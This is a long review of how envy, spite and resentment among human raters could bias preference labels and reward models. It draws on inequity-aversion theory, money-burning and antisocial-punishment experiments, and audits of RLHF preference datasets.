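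*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a broader result with two more unknowns, a rater's attention and any default lean she has towards one option. For any scores and attention levels a researcher proposes, some set of default leans reproduces the observed choices exactly. If seven raters in ten pick the mocking reply in the promotion case, its score may be 0.85 higher than the other reply's with no default lean, or 0.5 lower with a default lean of 1.35 towards it. Collecting more labels of the same kind or using a larger reward model does not help.

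### Choices on both sides of equality

Different kinds of choices can help. Alice has nothing to envy when Bob is behind, so her choices in that position may show how much she cares about him. The standard way to model this comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. If person i receives x_i and person j receives x_j, then i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

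The α term applies only when i is behind, and the β term only when i is ahead. Here a positive α means that i dislikes being behind. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other person lose $1.25. Someone with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and other economists have since measured both α and β in experiments.

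We can tell the two Alices apart by using separate weights, at least if caring stays constant. When Alice is ahead, E drops out and her utility is w_A + C·w_B. The envious Alice would then give up an hour to save Bob three, but the lukewarm one would not. We can therefore infer C from her choices when ahead, and then use her choices when behind to calculate E = (0.5 − 0.2)/1.2 = 0.25.

Caring need not stay constant, however. Many people care more about whoever is worse off, and they would also do less for Bob when he is ahead. The gap max(w_B − w_A, 0) is the same number as w_B − min(w_A, w_B), which means that Alice's utility can be written in two ways:

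w_A + C·w_B − E·max(w_B − w_A, 0) = w_A + (C − E)·w_B + E·min(w_A, w_B)

The left side describes a woman with the envious Alice's numbers, who cares about Bob at 0.5 and envies him at 0.25. The right side describes a woman with no envy, who cares about Bob at 0.25 and gives an extra 0.25 to whichever of them is worse off. The two sides are equal for every possible pair of outcomes, so no choice between outcomes for Alice and Bob could tell these women apart, even if they never made a mistake. Someone who wants to remove envy would still treat them differently, because Bob should get his hour from the woman on the left, while the woman on the right refuses him without any envy to remove.

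*Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) uses a similar formula to sort people by the weight they give another person's payoff. Competitive people give it negative weight whether ahead or behind. Difference-averse people give it positive weight when ahead and negative weight when behind. People with "social-welfare preferences" always give it positive weight, but more when they are ahead. After rescaling, the envious Alice gives Bob's payoff a weight of 1/3 when she is ahead and 1/6 when she is behind, so this scheme would place her in the social-welfare group, with people who want to help everyone, especially the worst-off.

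Charness and Rabin's formula also lets the weight fall when the other person has behaved badly, which adds something close to resentment. They argue that earlier experiments could not separate these motives. In the games behind the theory of inequity aversion, players could harm someone only when they also had a reason to retaliate, and the only plausible way to do harm also reduced inequality. Charness and Rabin therefore ran 29 games with 467 participants, and found that people harmed others more often when this increased inequality than when it reduced it. They warn that even this comparison is open to other explanations. The rater in the promotion case is in much the same position as a player in the older games, because the colleague is ahead of her, may have flattered his way there, and is the only person she can choose to mock.

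Even if Alice's concern for Bob is constant, pride can prevent her choices from revealing how strong it is. Fehr and Schmidt don't doubt that some people enjoy being ahead, but exclude them because such people would hardly affect the outcomes of the experiments they study. Suppose Alice has C = 0.8, E = 0.5, and a pride of 0.2 that applies when she is ahead. Her utility is then exactly 1.2 times the envious Alice's, whether she is ahead or behind, so she makes all the same choices. Yet removing her envy and pride would leave a weight of 0.8 on Bob, compared with 0.5 for the envious Alice.

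### Envy as a preference or as a mistake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases and errors. The paper proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

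The main result of "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's choices is not enough to identify what she wants. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd: she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway, she wants to do exactly what she does, or she wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image that is about equally simple, which reverses both what she wants and the way she acts on it. The paper measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. This length depends on the programming language, so the paper claims the result only for "reasonable" languages. It also conjectures that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, and gives arguments for this but no proof.

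A rater who picks the mockery may be choosing what they like, or may detest it and be choosing against their own preference. Developers rule out the second explanation by using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that people more often choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption because it concerns what counts as roughly rational behaviour and observation alone cannot establish it.

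The Bradley-Terry assumption doesn't determine whether envy is part of the planner or the reward function. The envious Alice may want to maximize w_A + 0.5w_B but judge outcomes badly whenever Bob is ahead. Her envy is then part of the planner, and an assistant that ignores it is correcting a mistake. Or she may want Bob to have less, in which case her envy is part of her reward function and the assistant is overruling her. Harsanyi seems to use the first explanation for temporary envy and the second for lasting envy.

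People can still make reasonable judgements about envy. They judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, but they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Raters elsewhere may therefore not share a developer's idea of what envy looks like.

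Russell also worries about self-esteem. If Alice thinks less of herself each time Bob succeeds, his success lowers w_A directly, and setting E to zero doesn't remove that effect. Russell notes that people dispute whether anyone can neatly separate a person's own well-being from her preferences about others. Ng would count Alice's unhappiness in any case, because it is a real feeling.

### Many raters, one score

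A reward model usually learns from many people, and its input doesn't identify them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input. Their examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week and the instructions she was following. A rater's envy also fits this definition.

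"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that comparisons with hidden context cannot in general reveal the average utility of each option, however many comparisons there are. In the promotion case, suppose seven raters in ten gain 1 from the mockery and the other three lose 5. The mockery then makes raters worse off by 0.8 on average. If the seven gained 5 and the three lost 1, it would make them better off by 3.2 on average. Either way, 70% of the labels would favor the mockery. In the paper's example, a college-advice chatbot learns to say less about a grant for poor students because most of its users are well off and find the information slightly annoying.

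If raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model instead learns to rank replies by "Borda count", the average probability that a reply beats each of the others. Under this ranking, a third reply can change the order of the first two. Suppose six raters in ten rank the mockery first, the helpful plan second and a bland expression of sympathy last, while the other four rank the plan first, the sympathy second and the mockery last. The mockery beats both the plan and the sympathy 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. The plan beats the mockery 40% of the time and the sympathy every time, so it averages 70% and gets the higher score. The score of a mocking reply therefore depends partly on which other replies developers happened to collect.

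Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their models predict a range of scores for each reply instead of one score, and the researchers measure how much of the variation the replies explain. On an Anthropic dataset, one version explained 89% of the variation in labels for helpfulness and 77% in labels for harmlessness, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without marking which was which. A low figure shows that there is hidden context but doesn't identify it. Envious raters, raters with a different sense of humour and raters who read the instructions differently could all lower the figure. And if nearly all raters share the same envy, they will agree and the method will not detect it.

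Asking raters to rank several replies would provide more information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the different types of rater in a mixed group, and that researchers need rankings of at least three replies to do so. For example, half of one group might rank the replies mockery, plan, sympathy, and the other half the exact reverse. In a second group, half might rank them plan, mockery, sympathy, and the other half the reverse of that. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both groups, but the rankings differ. Rankings can therefore separate raters who like mockery from raters who don't, but they can't separate raters who like it out of envy from those who just find it funny.

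### Who writes the request

Labels from ordinary users raise a further problem, because the person who chooses between the replies also wrote the request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyse this in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* using causal inference, which estimates what would happen if one thing changed and the rest stayed the same. Drawing causal conclusions from preference labels requires, among other things, that no hidden factor affects both which replies a person sees and which ones she likes. Medical expertise is such a factor, because medical experts ask technical questions and also prefer technical answers.

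Envious people may write a disproportionate share of the complaints about successful colleagues, which changes how often mockery is preferred in the data. Suppose one user in five is envious and prefers a reply that mocks the colleague 90% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If envious users write 60% of the complaints about a colleague's promotion and all users label the replies to their own complaints, the mocking reply would get 66% of the labels. If developers instead gave the same complaints to users at random, it would get 42%. The 66% figure is the right one for a developer who wants to please the people who send such complaints, but it doesn't show that most users like to see successful colleagues mocked.

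Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much such a link can reduce a reward model's accuracy. They used an extended version of the dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues studied, with simulated raters who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness. When each kind of rater saw only the matching kind of request, all three reward models did well on the combinations of rater and request seen in training. On new combinations, such as a helpfulness rater with a request designed to elicit harm, accuracy fell below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data mixed raters and requests.

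They found a similar problem with qualities that often occur together in replies. In another experiment, simulated raters cared about truthfulness and about following instructions, and the researchers varied how closely the two were correlated in the training data. On test replies where the two qualities conflicted, the reward model was right 64.5% of the time when it had been trained with no correlation and 57.8% of the time when the correlation was 0.9. If the funniest replies in a dataset are usually the ones that belittle somebody, a reward model will have the same difficulty learning which quality raters like.

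### Data that would help

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning requests at random and deliberately varying the features of replies, instead of collecting whatever users produce. For envy, the obvious feature to vary is who is ahead. A developer could write a second version of the promotion case in which the user, not the colleague, got the job, and show each version to randomly chosen raters. If raters pick the mockery equally often in both versions, they probably just like the jokes. If they pick it only when the colleague won, they are responding to his success, although sympathy for the user would have the same effect.

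Comparisons that leave out the rater could separate envy from sympathy for whoever is worse off. A sympathetic rater should give extra weight to the worse-off of two strangers, whereas an envious rater minds only people who are ahead of *her*. Sympathy is a serious explanation, since Charness and Rabin found that participants cared how money was divided among other people. The test is less clear in the promotion case, where a paid rater is already an outsider and may be taking the user's side.

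Russell says in a note that envy usually attaches to visible things such as status and possessions, rather than to well-being, which suggests another useful variation. If he is right, Alice's envy should not affect whether she helps Bob in ways that nobody can see, such as letting him sleep better. Her choices about private benefits would then reveal C, while her choices about public benefits would reveal C − E.

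Choices with no comparison person would help account for the noise. Alice gives her own well-being a weight of 1/τ when Bob is absent, compared with (1 + E)/τ when he is ahead. With τ = 1, both Alices would take a gain of 1 for themselves about 73% of the time when alone. With Bob ahead and unaffected by the choice, the envious Alice would take it 78% of the time and the lukewarm Alice still 73%. A researcher would need roughly 1,400 choices in each setting to detect that difference reliably, and would have to assume that Alice is equally careful in both. Even then, the difference could come from favouring whoever is worse off, since someone who does so also gives her own gains more weight while she is behind.

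The equivalent for preference labels is a joke that doesn't involve a rival, such as one about the office printer. Raters have to compare that joke with the mockery, either directly or by comparing both with the same other replies. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that scores can be compared meaningfully only between items connected by similar comparisons.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking raters for their reasons. A rater who writes "this one is funnier" or "he needs practical help" gives developers information they couldn't get from her choice alone. Reasons are less reliable for distinguishing envy from resentment, but developers can test predictions based on them. If a rater says she picked the mockery because the promotion was unfair, she should stop picking it when the request adds that the colleague had the better sales figures.

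## Experiments and surveys on envy, spite and pleasure in misfortune

Economists can test directly whether people want others to be worse off by giving strangers money and letting them destroy one another's. Nobody can keep what another player loses, so destroying money earns the destroyer nothing and often costs something. If Alice would pay to make Bob poorer, she seems to have some envy or malice, unless she is afraid of him or angry about how he got his money. Depending on the experiment's design, between none and more than three-quarters of participants choose to make others poorer, and fear and anger explain much of the variation.

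### Burning unearned money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) ran an experiment at Warwick University with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four. In a ten-round betting game, each player received an allowance and chose how much of it to risk. Two players in each group got a 30% larger allowance and then a cash gift, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. The favoured players ended up with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Each player then decided once, anonymously, whether to pay to "eliminate" the others' money. The price varied between sessions from 2p to 25p for each pound destroyed.

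Overall, 62.5% of players paid to destroy someone's money, and the average player lost almost half of what they had. Zizzo and Oswald had assumed that a price of 25p would nearly stop this. That price had no detectable effect on how many people destroyed money, although the average amount destroyed fell from about £5.60 at the lower prices to £3.15. Confusion explains little of this behaviour. Among players who heard an extra explanation that they could not gain by destroying money, and who showed in a questionnaire that they understood the game, 58% still did so.

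Most burners burned the richest of the other players at least as much as the second richest, and the second at least as much as the third. Envy would explain this, but the richest players were nearly always the ones with the gift. Zizzo and Oswald therefore compared how much burning increased with each extra unit of winnings and with each unit of gift. A player who minds only that someone else has more should treat the two alike. The players without gifts burned gifts much more heavily than winnings, and together destroyed about one unit for every unit of gift. The favoured players did the reverse, possibly because they expected to be burned and wanted to retaliate.

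The players without gifts probably acted at least partly on resentment, since they had a fair complaint about the procedure. But the favoured players had not chosen their surnames, and burning their money compensated nobody. Similarly, if a director promotes a flatterer over better staff, a colleague who jokes about the flatterer punishes the person who gained from the decision rather than the director who made it. Zizzo and Oswald conclude that burning may come from envy or a concern for fairness.

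Their players may also have burned others' money because they expected to lose their own. Zizzo, in *Fear the Evil Eye*, reduced this motive by carrying out only one player's decision, chosen at random afterwards, so that a player whose decision counted could not lose money to the others. Almost half the players still burned money, and they eliminated about 23% of the others' earnings. Zizzo (2016), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, discusses three similar experiments, in which 80% of those who burned or redistributed money followed the same pattern of reducing the richest players' earnings the most. Players at an arbitrary disadvantage again targeted money that had been given out arbitrarily, while the favoured players did not care how anyone had got their money.

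### Destruction between equals

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tested whether people would destroy money when there was no inequality to correct. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements, a job similar to paid labelling. In each round, a student evaluated one to three advertisements and then decided how much of an anonymous partner's pay to destroy, up to 80 cents. Destroying the money was free, and both partners had the same chances of a high or a low income.

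When partners could see what the other had done, students destroyed their partner's money in 8.5% of decisions. In a second version, chance also destroyed a random amount, so the victim usually couldn't tell malice from bad luck. Students then destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions, with no sign of a decline over the rounds. Those with low pay destroyed no more than those with high pay, which is evidence against envy as the motive. Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the destruction to pleasure in being nasty, although they concede that some students may have attacked because they expected their partners to.

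The estimate from forty students who repeatedly met the same partner is imprecise, but later experiments show a similar effect of concealment. Jeon and Mago (2026) review many of them in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*. In a version by Abbink and Herrmann, strangers met only once and paid a fifth of the value of the damage they caused. About 26% destroyed money when the loss could be attributed to chance, compared with 10% when their choice was visible.

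Contests also test for envy, which should lead losers to attack winners. In an experiment by Jauernig and colleagues, described by Jeon and Mago, people competed and could then destroy one another's money. Winners attacked losers more than other losers did, while winners and losers attacked winners equally. Winners have nothing to envy losers for. They may attack because they enjoy being ahead, which is the kind of pride that Russell wanted to discount along with envy, or because they fear that the losers will attack first.

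### Fear of being hit first

In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, 56% of the people who destroyed their partner's money when the loss could be blamed on chance expected their partner to do the same to them. Among those who destroyed it openly, 86% expected this. These answers don't show that fear caused the destruction, since a malicious person may assume that everyone else is malicious too. A better test is to give only one of the two players the power to destroy money.

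Jeon and Mago report several experiments that test whether people harm others who cannot harm them. Abbink and de Haan let players pay to disable a partner, which destroyed everything the partner had earned so far, reduced the partner's later earnings and made retaliation impossible. The destruction rate reached 77.8% when both players had this power, but nobody used it when only one player had it. Simunovic and colleagues found that about half of participants attacked when both players could, compared with 4% when only one could. Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5% of people destroyed a stranger's money even though the stranger could do nothing to them, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that about 11% did so in another one-sided experiment.

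The colleague in the promotion case can't retaliate against a rater, so these one-sided figures, from zero to 15.5%, are a better guide to what raters might do than the 39.4% that Abbink and Sadrieh found. Even these figures may include people who destroyed money out of boredom, because a participant with only one decision to make may want to do *something*. Jeon and Mago report that Müller and colleagues greatly reduced destruction by giving people another activity. Raters usually have plenty to do, and they have to pick one of two replies anyway.

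Zizzo's figure of almost half is much higher, although his players also had little to fear. But their winnings were unequal, and the obvious explanation is that people attack more when someone is ahead of them.

### Ninety-five studies together

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) pools 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people reduced someone else's income in 29% of the decisions where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum possible amount. The figure depends heavily on the game. It was 60% in "vendetta" games, where two players take turns to steal from each other at a cost, and 14% in games where people cooperate and can punish one another.

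Money-burning games like Zizzo and Oswald's differ from Abbink and Sadrieh's mainly in that players can start out unequal. Players destroyed money less often in the games that allowed inequality (23% of decisions) than in the others (34%), which is the reverse of what we would expect if being behind drove people to destroy. When Karakostas and colleagues accounted for other differences between the studies, they still found no sign that players at an arbitrary disadvantage destroyed more than players who were equal, although they had predicted that they would. They suggest that disadvantaged players may expect richer players to leave their money alone and may do the same for them, or that dislike of inequality may not affect hostile choices in the same way as generous ones.

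These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the studies also differ in price, country and rules, and the rate of destruction ranged from 0 to 88% across treatments. An experiment that varies only one thing, such as who got the gift, is better evidence about that thing. Still, the result is a reason for caution about treating destruction as a measure of envy. The effect of a fair procedure was more consistent. People chose to destroy about nine percentage points less often when their incomes came from an equal endowment or an equal rate of pay for work.

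Karakostas and colleagues found no sign that journals exaggerate how nasty people are by favoring shocking results. After adjusting for other differences, published studies reported less destruction than unpublished ones. Laboratory experiments don't seem to exaggerate it either. In the destruction and money-burning games, the rate of destruction was about 17 percentage points higher online than in a laboratory, and higher still in field experiments. Most people who label AI outputs also do so online, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of being online from the effect of recruiting different people.

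### Anger at unfair treatment

People may destroy someone else's money to protest against an injustice or because they enjoy the other person's loss, and a survey of who destroys money would count both the same way. Jeon and Mago describe two experiments that help to separate these motives. In the first, by Grosch and Rau, participants did a work task, and a discriminatory rule then denied some of them any pay, however well they had performed. Each unpaid worker could destroy the earnings of a paid one. Unpaid workers destroyed significantly more under this rule than when pay depended on performance or on pure chance.

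Grosch and Rau also measured how much each person disliked inequality. When the rule based pay on performance or chance, this dislike helped to explain who destroyed more. Under the discriminatory rule, almost all the unpaid workers destroyed a lot, whether or not they disliked inequality and whatever they believed about who deserved the money. Their coworkers had no part in making the rule. If raters behave the same way, a label that mocks a promoted colleague may be a protest against favouritism that the colleague did nothing to cause.

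The second experiment took place in Japan during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government had asked businesses to close. Takahashi and Tanaka found that people would pay to reduce donations to shops that stayed open. When they learned that a shop was following safety rules or was close to bankruptcy, the extra reductions disappeared. This test is much like adding a sentence about the colleague's sales figures to the promotion case, and the experiment suggests that such information can change how a large group of people responds, at least when it provides a good excuse.

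### Punishing people who cooperate

Resentment can't explain every attack on someone who has treated others well. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In each round, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gained from contributions but each player earned more by keeping everything. After seeing what the others had given, a player could spend one token to remove three from any other player. Each group played ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished whom.

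In every city, students punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens, and in some places it was as harsh as the punishment of freeloaders. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Where it was common, punishing freeloaders did less to raise their contributions. Average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative.

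Envy of earnings can't explain this. Suppose one player contributes 5 tokens and another contributes 15. Both get the same return from the project, so the generous player ends the round 10 tokens behind. If the player who gave 5 then spends a token to punish her, the gap grows to 12. The punisher was already ahead, so minding being behind is no reason to do this, and disliking inequality would be a reason not to.

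Herrmann and colleagues present evidence that revenge is one reason students punished cooperators. Students who were punished in one round punished cooperators more in the next, even though they could only guess that cooperators had punished them. The link was highly significant in seven of the 16 groups and weaker or absent in the others. Some students may also have disliked looking bad beside someone more generous, but the experiment didn't measure that.

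A company that recruits raters in several countries can't assume that they all have the same hostile motives. The differences between cities were much clearer for antisocial punishment than for the punishment of freeloaders, so anger at unfairness may vary less from place to place than spite does. But students who play ten rounds with the same group have a history with one another that raters don't have with the people in the texts they read.

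### The average dislike of inequality

Other researchers have estimated how much people dislike being behind others (α) and being ahead of them (β), the two parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles. The mean of α was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and the mean of β was 0.331. An earlier version by Nunnari reported means of 0.426 and 0.290 and called the parameters "envy" and "guilt", while the later version uses the more cautious "sensitivity" to disadvantageous and advantageous inequality.

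In a game for two, someone who is behind will pay £1 to reduce the other's money only if the other loses more than (1 + α)/α pounds, which is £3.14 for the mean α. Someone who is ahead will give up £1 if the other gains more than (1 − β)/β pounds, which is £2.02 for the mean β. A person with average parameters is thus willing both to harm a richer stranger and to help a poorer one, but each pound they give up must have a larger effect when they do harm. If developers removed everything that this person's choices reveal about their feelings toward other people, they would remove more willingness to help than willingness to harm.

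The average may not describe any one person. A mean of 0.467 could come from a group where everyone has that value, or from one where a third of people have an α of 1.4 and the rest have zero. In the second group, most people would never pay to harm someone richer, but the remaining third would pay £1 to destroy as little as £1.72 of that person's money. Nunnari's earlier version reports large differences between individuals and between studies, with estimates that vary by task and participants. Knowing each person's exact α still wouldn't separate envy from extra concern for whoever is worse off.

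### From destroying money to choosing a reply

Labelling shares some of the conditions that make people more destructive. Labellers give up nothing by picking the mocking reply, and Karakostas and colleagues found that people in destruction and money-burning games destroyed about six percentage points less often when they had to pay to do it. The colleague will also never know who picked the reply. Abbink and Sadrieh's results suggest that this kind of concealment matters a lot, although their students were hiding from someone who could retaliate.

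The rater's employer may be able to see her label, which could restrain her. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Vorlaufer with 480 people in rural Namibia. When participants had to tell the experimenter what they had done, 15.8% destroyed money, compared with 29.8% when they were anonymous only to one another. When they were also anonymous to the experimenter, the figure was 19.4%, so more anonymity doesn't always mean more destruction. Karakostas and colleagues estimate that an audience other than the victim reduces destruction by 15 to 20 percentage points, but only four treatments in their data had such an audience.

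A rater may also feel less responsible because her label is one of thousands. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of shared responsibility on 795 Slovak students, who could pay a small amount to reduce an anonymous person's reward. When students decided alone, 4% did so. Others decided in groups of three, knowing that one member's choice, drawn at random, would count for the whole group and that nobody would learn whose it was. Of these, 13% chose to reduce the reward. The figure was 7% when group members could see one another's choices, and 2% when they had to discuss and agree on the decision.

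The effect of group cover also appeared in a nationally representative sample of 4,243 Slovak adults. Combining labels in a reward model gives each rater similar cover, and raters who work alone don't have to justify their choices to anyone. Asking several raters to discuss a pair and agree on a label might reduce spite, but it would also remove honest disagreement. Nobody in these experiments was judging text, however.

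Bauer and colleagues then gave another 3,349 adults the option of helping the other person as well as the option of harming them. These adults were less destructive overall than those who could only harm or do nothing. The two samples were similar, though not the same, and Bauer and colleagues take the result as a reason to be careful with the high rates in standard destruction games. A rater who chooses between a helpful reply and a mocking one always has a harmless alternative, so she might behave more like the people in this last experiment, especially if the helpful reply is good.

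Using real money may make little difference to how people choose in these experiments. According to Jeon and Mago, Masclet and Rebière compared real with hypothetical payoffs and found that real money slightly reduced the amount people destroyed but left the pattern of their choices unchanged. This makes it harder to dismiss the experiments on the grounds that raters have nothing to win or lose. A bigger difference between the experiments and rating is that participants usually compare a stranger's payoff with their own, whereas the rater in the promotion case has no payoff. As far as she can see, neither reply takes anything from the colleague.

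Jeon and Mago's model of destruction includes one term for the pleasure of the destructive act itself and another for pleasure that grows with the amount of damage. A rater who picks mockery causes the colleague almost no damage, so the second term is close to zero. If people in the laboratory destroy money mainly because they want the victim to have less, they would have little reason to act on that wish when labelling, but if they mainly enjoy the act, they could enjoy it when labelling without paying. Price had little effect on the number of burners in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, which fits enjoyment of the act slightly better, but those burners were also responding to people who had been favoured unfairly, and resentment of that unfairness is a third motive.

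Schadenfreude requires no act, so a destruction game can miss it. A student who is pleased that a rival failed a driving test might refuse to pay even a penny to make it happen, and the game would not detect her pleasure. Researchers can instead ask people what they enjoy. *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a study in which 71 participants chose between unpleasant jobs. Of these, 26.8% chose to put insects into what they believed was a grinder, and those with sadistic tendencies who made this choice reported more pleasure than people who chose another job. But the participants had no reason to envy the insects and thought they were killing them, so the study is evidence of sadism rather than of pleasure at an envied person's bad luck. A rater reading a joke about a colleague's failure is more like the student than like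 someone who destroys another player's money or kills insects, because the rater did not cause the failure.

People can still be hostile to a stranger if they know something about him. In an online experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, Chowdhury and colleagues gave more than 400 Americans the power to reduce another person's income at no cost or risk to themselves. When they knew nothing about the other person, 11.5% used it. Learning that the other person had a different income increased destruction mainly among Republicans. Learning the other person's politics increased it in both parties, but more among Democrats, who responded to politics whatever the other person earned. The texts that raters judge often include far more information about the people in them, so a rater's political dislike of someone who is mocked could easily be mistaken for envy if that person is also rich.

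Even a small hostile minority can affect a reward model if everyone else is undecided. Suppose 11% of raters are hostile and always pick the mocking reply, while the rest split evenly. The mocking reply then gets 55.5% of the labels and a score 0.22 higher than the helpful reply. If 62.5% of raters were hostile, the same share as burned money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, it would get 81% of the labels and score 1.47 higher. In the simplified model of training described earlier, with a drift penalty of λ = 0.1, even the smaller score gap would multiply the odds of mockery by about nine. If the undecided raters instead preferred the helpful reply by three to two, the helpful reply would get most of the labels despite the hostile 11%.

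## What audits of preference datasets find

The money-burning experiments are only indirect evidence of how often hostility affects preference labels. Researchers can also audit the labels directly by looking for properties that predict which reply raters choose. Several audits have found strong preferences about refusals, profanity, jokes and harmful requests, but none measured envy. These preferences differ sharply between datasets.

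### How an audit names what raters reward

Many earlier studies tested a specific guess, such as that raters like long replies. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for preferences that nobody had thought to test for. They distinguish the preferences a dataset could reveal from those its labels do reveal. For example, if both replies to every complaint about a colleague are kind to the colleague, the labels can't reveal a preference for mockery, however envious the raters are.

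The researchers first convert each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns 32 features and rebuilds each difference from about four of them. A feature's value is positive when reply A has more of some property than reply B, negative when B has more, and zero when the feature plays no part in the difference.

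A language model then reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what distinguishes the replies, such as one refusing the request. It does this five times with different samples. A second model applies each description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's values. If that match is not statistically significant, they drop the feature.

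Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a + b·z + c·l)

Here z is the feature's value, l is the difference in word count, and b is the effect to be measured. Without the term for length, any feature common in long replies could look popular just because raters like long replies. The researchers convert b into a change in a reply's chance of winning. They can't tell whether a feature caused raters' choices, but they point out that a reward model can learn the feature either way.

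The researchers compared how well the features and a reward model trained on the same labels predicted raters' choices, using AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, the features scored only 0.587 against the reward model's 0.789, so most of what the reward model learned there is still unidentified. The researchers also checked the features against written explanations that some raters had given for their choices. About 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

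The method uses only the replies. Movva and colleagues found that adding the request did not consistently improve predictions, perhaps because replies tend to repeat the important details. Leaving out the request could be a serious problem for envy, since often only the request makes clear who is ahead of whom. In the promotion case, the method would probably describe the mocking reply as a joke in place of advice, and it might describe a joke about the office printer the same way.

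### Hostile and unsafe content in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets, after removing requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The table gives their estimates for features related to hostile or unsafe content.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
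|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Has a neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |
| PRISM | Avoids inflammatory or partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils a request that violates content guidelines | +10 | 15% |

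LMArena is a website where users write a request, read replies from two models and vote for one. Its users' strongest preference is against refusals. In the pairs that scored highest for refusal, one reply had correctly refused a toxic request, and users overwhelmingly chose the other. Annoyance at refusals explains only part of this, because users still preferred sexual content after the researchers removed every pair in which either reply refused.

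These votes are weak evidence about hostility towards real people. All four excerpts that Movva and colleagues print are requests for sexual or grotesque fiction about invented characters, and the users chose the replies that contained the stories they had asked for.

The datasets differ partly because their labels come from different sources and serve different purposes. Anthropic asked paid workers which reply was more helpful or more harmless. On LMArena, the voter also wrote the request, and someone who asks for an obscene story is unlikely to vote for a refusal. The Reddit dataset uses users' votes on one another's comments. Tulu 3 includes ratings by GPT-4o, an AI model, so some of its labels don't record a human preference.

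The way developers produce the replies also makes a difference. PRISM and another dataset, Community Alignment, both asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 different models and differ in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment had a single model write four replies meant to express different values, so they differ mainly in content. None of the features found in Community Alignment concerns insults or refusals. Its raters may be as hostile as any others, but they had few chances to express hostility through their choices between these replies.

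Flippant jokes make a reply more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena and less likely to win in HH-RLHF. The mocking reply in the promotion case might therefore win in one dataset and lose in another even if both groups of raters were equally envious.

Reading the pairs can show that a feature which seems to reveal raters' attitudes to other people has another explanation. Raters in Community Alignment were far less likely to choose replies that emphasised environmental sustainability (−34 points), although 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked. For example, one user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit and got a lecture about renting clothes. The same raters preferred replies that did *not* emphasise community or social ties (+20 points) and avoided replies about luxury and exclusivity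 (−10 points). These preferences could reflect selfishness and resentment towards the rich, but irrelevance or a limited budget would explain them just as well.

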